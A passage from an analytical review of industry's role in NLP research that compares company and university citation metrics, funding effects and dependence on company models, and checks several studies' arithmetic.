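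A register would also not help academics who need companies' computers. Abdalla and colleagues propose publicly controlled infrastructure for them, which taxes on industry could fund. In its *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an advocacy group whose members take no Big Tech money, asks for infrastructure free of state influence as well as company influence. Its members describe targeted cuts by US government bodies to research on technology's harms, and a government that controlled the computers could pressure researchers in the same way.

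## Whether company papers are cited more

Most respondents to the NLP Community Metasurvey expected companies to produce the most widely cited papers of the next decade. Papers with company authors or funding already attract more citations on average. In the 2023 study, though, this advantage comes from a handful of firms. Some of the most striking claims in later work are wrong when the arithmetic is checked.

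### Citations per year and the h-index

Abdalla and colleagues compared companies and universities on two measures. One is time-normalised citations, a paper's citations divided by the number of years since it came out. A 2012 paper with 100 citations by 2022 scores 10. Dividing by age keeps older papers from scoring higher just because they have had longer to be cited.

An institution's h-index is the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations each. It grows with the number of papers. If a laboratory has ten papers, with 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 citation, its h-index is 5. A laboratory with ten times as many papers, ten at each of those citation counts, has an h-index of 10, although its typical paper is cited no more often.

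| Institution | h-index | Median citations per year | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 123 | 2.82 | 16 | 61 |
| Alphabet | 104 | 4.50 | 21 | 82 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 95 | 2.14 | 15 | 65 |
| IBM | 94 | 1.60 | 11 | 74 |
| Stanford | 81 | 3.20 | 21 | 130 |
| Meta | 77 | 8.00 | 20 | 114 |
| Average company | 17 | 1.77 | 7 | 21 |
| Average university | 5 | 1.74 | 11 | 19 |

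Microsoft ranks first on the h-index partly because it is large and has published NLP papers since 1992. Meta, which started much later, has by far the highest yearly median in the table.

Meta leads only when citations are divided by a paper's age. In total citations, its median paper has 20 and Stanford's has 21. Dividing by age also tends to raise the scores of institutions whose papers are recent. Gnewuch and Ruas found that AI papers most often cite work that is two years old, and that citations then drop steeply. A three-year-old paper's average therefore covers mainly its most-cited years, while the average for an IBM paper from 1995 also includes decades of few citations. The field was also much smaller in 1995, so fewer people could cite the paper when it was new.

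### Which companies have an advantage

The average company and the average university have almost the same yearly median, 1.77 and 1.74. But these averages give every institution equal weight, so Netflix counts as much as Microsoft. A fairer test compares the ten companies and the ten universities with the highest h-indexes. The companies' yearly medians average 3.4 and the universities' 2.3. Meta, Salesforce and Alphabet account for the whole difference, because the other seven companies also average 2.3. IBM and Amazon fall below even the average university.

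The university figures contain some errors. One of the top ten is "University of Technology", which is only part of several universities' names. York University ranks above New York University, probably because the search matched "York University" inside "New York University".

A few papers with a huge number of citations can pull an institution's mean far above its median. The ratio of mean to median averages 4.0 across the ten leading companies and 4.4 across the ten leading universities. It is 5.7 for Meta and 6.2 for Stanford. Abdalla and colleagues cite Meta's gap when they suggest that companies have more "one-hit successes" while university research is more regular, but these ratios don't show that difference.

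They give Netflix as a contrasting example of even citation, with a mean of 17.67 citations per paper and a median of 16. Given its h-index of 2, these figures are possible only if Netflix had three papers, one with at least 35 citations, one with 16 and one with at most 2.

They also base the suggestion on companies' higher average h-index, but a single paper, even one with 10,000 citations, can raise an h-index by no more than one. A high h-index requires many well-cited papers, so the companies' higher average is evidence against the suggestion.

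A more basic limit of the comparison is that many company papers are also university papers. A paper counts for every institution its authors list, so a highly cited paper by Meta and Johns Hopkins raises the figures for both. In Bosten and Kleinberg's data, about nine in ten company papers also have an author from outside industry.

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this overlap by sorting papers from AI conferences into those by academics alone, by company researchers alone, and by both together. The researchers called a paper highly cited if, five years after publication, it was among the 10% most cited papers from its year. Among papers from 2015, those by company teams were 74% more likely to be highly cited than those by academic teams. Joint papers did best, including at NLP conferences, but their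 lead disappeared after adjustments for field and team size. Company teams' advantage over academic teams remained after adjustments for field, team size, seniority and prestige.

The advantage may be fairly new. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, also found that AI papers with company authors are cited more. They contrast this with an earlier study by Hartmann and Henkel, which covered 15,000 conference articles from 2004 to 2016 and found no significant advantage for companies.

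### Papers with company funding

For the papers from their ten AI conferences, Gnewuch and Ruas also compared citations by type of funder.

| Funders named on the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Only public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

Company-funded papers have about twice the median citations of papers with other funders, which have more than four times the median of papers that name no funder. Naming any funder is therefore associated with a larger proportional difference in citations than naming a company rather than another funder. Gnewuch and Ruas did not adjust these figures for field, year or team size.

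The citation totals also look too high. Multiplying each group's mean by its number of papers gives a total of about 6.7 million citations, but the study's abstract gives about 2.3 million for the conference papers, and its overview of the data gives 6.0 million for a larger set of AI papers. The order of the three groups may well be right, but the medians are less certain.

To follow the trend over time, Gnewuch and Ruas devised the Citation Preference Ratio. It divides the number of citations a group of papers receives by the number it would receive if its share of citations matched its share of papers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are company-funded, and AI papers cite the whole set 5,000 times. A matching share for the company-funded papers would be 10%, or 500 citations. If they get 600, their ratio is 1.2.

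The ratio for company-funded papers passed 1 in 2021. Unfunded papers had a higher ratio until 2022, though it had been falling since 2019. These ratios are hard to reconcile with the table. The ratio equals a group's mean citations divided by the mean for all papers, and the means in the table would give about 2.3 for company-funded papers and 0.4 for unfunded ones. The difference is probably because the trend includes citations to older papers and to papers from outside the ten conferences, many of which name no funder. If so, the rise since 2019 may partly reflect AI researchers citing newer work.

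The study reports that 12% of company-funded papers are highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of unfunded papers. Each percentage is the group's h-index divided by its number of papers. For company-funded papers, that is 570 divided by 4,801. This calculation favours company-funded papers, the smallest of the three groups, because the h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers. For the two imaginary laboratories above, it would give 50% for the small one and 10% for the large one, although their papers are equally well cited.

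The calculation also counts a company-funded paper as highly cited at 570 citations, but a paper with other funders only at 893. If the threshold were 570 for both groups, the share of papers with other funders that count as highly cited would probably be well above 4%.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and conclude that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. But the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, which is 1.8%. It is also unclear what they correlated, because they attribute the number to Levene's test, which checks whether groups are equally spread out and does not produce a correlation. Even if funding type explained only 1.8% of the variation, one group's median could still be double another's, because citation counts vary so much within each group.

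The study's title says that company-funded papers show "greater insularity", meaning that they favour each other in their citations. Gnewuch and Ruas measured this by taking the share of citations that company-funded papers give to other company-funded papers and subtracting the average share across all three groups. The difference was 2 percentage points, which is smaller than the equivalent figure for either of the other two groups.

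Between 2018 and 2022, the share of references that went to company-funded work rose by 41% in company-funded papers, 44% in papers with other funders and 39% in unfunded papers. Because the increases were similar, there is little sign that company-funded papers are becoming more insular in what they cite.

Company employees may be more inward-looking than company-funded academics. Liang and colleagues found that company teams cite other company teams more than expected, and that academic teams show a weaker preference for other academic teams.

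### The models and datasets that NLP papers depend on

A paper's reference list includes both works the paper depends on and works it mentions in passing. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues tried to isolate the works that papers depend on. They read a random sample of 100 of the 829 main papers at EMNLP 2022. Of the 100, 44 had at least one company author, but only 23 had a majority of company authors. In 87, the researchers used a pre-trained model, a language model that somebody has already trained on a large body of text and that other researchers adapt or test.

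For each paper, they recorded four kinds of key work: the pre-trained models, the datasets, the previous best results that the paper set out to beat, and, for papers that worked under some restriction, the results of unrestricted systems. If one model was built from another, they traced it back to the original. In all four categories, most of the key works published in 2022 came from companies.

Aitken and colleagues compared this with the share of all 2022 ACL Anthology papers that have company authors, which they put at 13.3%. They concluded that NLP papers rely on company work at least three times as much as one would expect.

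This comparison uses two definitions of a company. The 13.3% comes from the 2023 study's automatic count, which looked only for 100 large technology firms, while Aitken and colleagues counted any for-profit company among the key works. If the expected share is the 36% from Bosten and Kleinberg's broader count, a bare majority of key works would be 1.4 times the expected number. Even if companies had produced every key work, the ratio would be only 2.8, so "at least three times" cannot be right on this baseline. If the expected share is the 44% from Aitken and colleagues' own sample, a bare majority would be just 1.1 times the expected number.

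Companies still produced most of the key works, and 87% of papers used a pre-trained model. But each citation counts separately, so a popular model such as Google's BERT is counted again for every paper that uses it. This is a reasonable way to measure dependence, but a few models could account for much of the result.

Companies play a much smaller role in full reference lists. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, looked up the institutions behind about 467,000 references in ACL, EMNLP and NAACL papers from 2000 to 2022. Companies made up 18% of the institutions behind the references and 20% of those behind the papers themselves. A slightly lower figure for references is expected, since they reach back to years when companies published less. Together with the EMNLP sample, this suggests that NLP researchers depend on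 companies far more for models and datasets than for the rest of what they read.

Aitken and colleagues also checked whether companies make bigger advances on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their systems. Academic papers claimed record scores 36 times and company papers 33 times. The average company improvement was more than twice the academic one in relative terms, but the two were nearly identical in absolute terms.

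The results differ because relative gains are largest where the old score was low. An improvement of 2 points is a gain of 100% on a score of 2, but only 2.5% on a score of 80. Aitken and colleagues suggest that companies may prefer new tasks on which nobody has done well yet, or may be better at them. So the result reflects which tasks companies choose more than how much better their systems are.

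They state that their work does not prove corporate capture, meaning companies using their influence to affect the direction and findings of research. Proving it would require showing that researchers would have asked different questions, or discussed their results differently, if they had not depended on companies.

### What citations can show

A researcher who adapts a company's model or uses its software has to cite it, whatever they think of it. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a machine-learning library from Meta, whose paper both academics and companies cite. Such citations show that people use a tool, and may also show that they depend on it if there is no good alternative.

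Visibility probably explains some of the company advantage. Färber and Tampakis found that papers with company authors get considerably more attention online, as measured by a score that weights newspaper articles above blog posts and blog posts above tweets. A famous company name could attract journalists and citations to an ordinary paper, but a good paper would also attract both.

Citations also vary by venue. Jurgens matched NLP papers at general machine-learning conferences with similar papers at *ACL venues and found that the machine-learning conference papers had 75% to 118% more citations. This cannot explain differences within the ACL Anthology, but it could affect the results of Gnewuch and Ruas, who pool ACL and EMNLP with machine-learning conferences such as ICLR and ICML. If companies disproportionately fund papers at the more visible conferences, some of the apparent effect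 of their funding is due to the venue.

Sharing code does not seem to explain the citation advantage. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) found that company papers in that field were cited far more, although academics released code just as often. In the EMNLP sample, code was released for 75% of company papers, compared with 94% of academic ones.

Better research could also explain part of the gap, and the adjustments that Liang and colleagues made don't rule that out. But they also measured novelty, by how unusual the combinations of works in a paper's references were, and academic teams scored higher. In 2020 their median score was 2.8 times that of company teams. Unusual references are only a rough sign of original ideas, but the result is a reason not to treat citations as a ranking of research quality.

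None of these studies can show how much of the company advantage comes from use, visibility or quality, because their data record which papers cite which, but not why. Reading the sentences around each citation would at least distinguish the tools a paper uses from the ideas it builds on.

Citation counts would not show whether companies influence which questions researchers ask. A laboratory might drop a line of work because it does not suit the available models, and papers that were never written cannot be cited. Aitken and colleagues suggest comparing how research developed in periods, or branches of NLP, where companies had a large presence with those where they had a small one.
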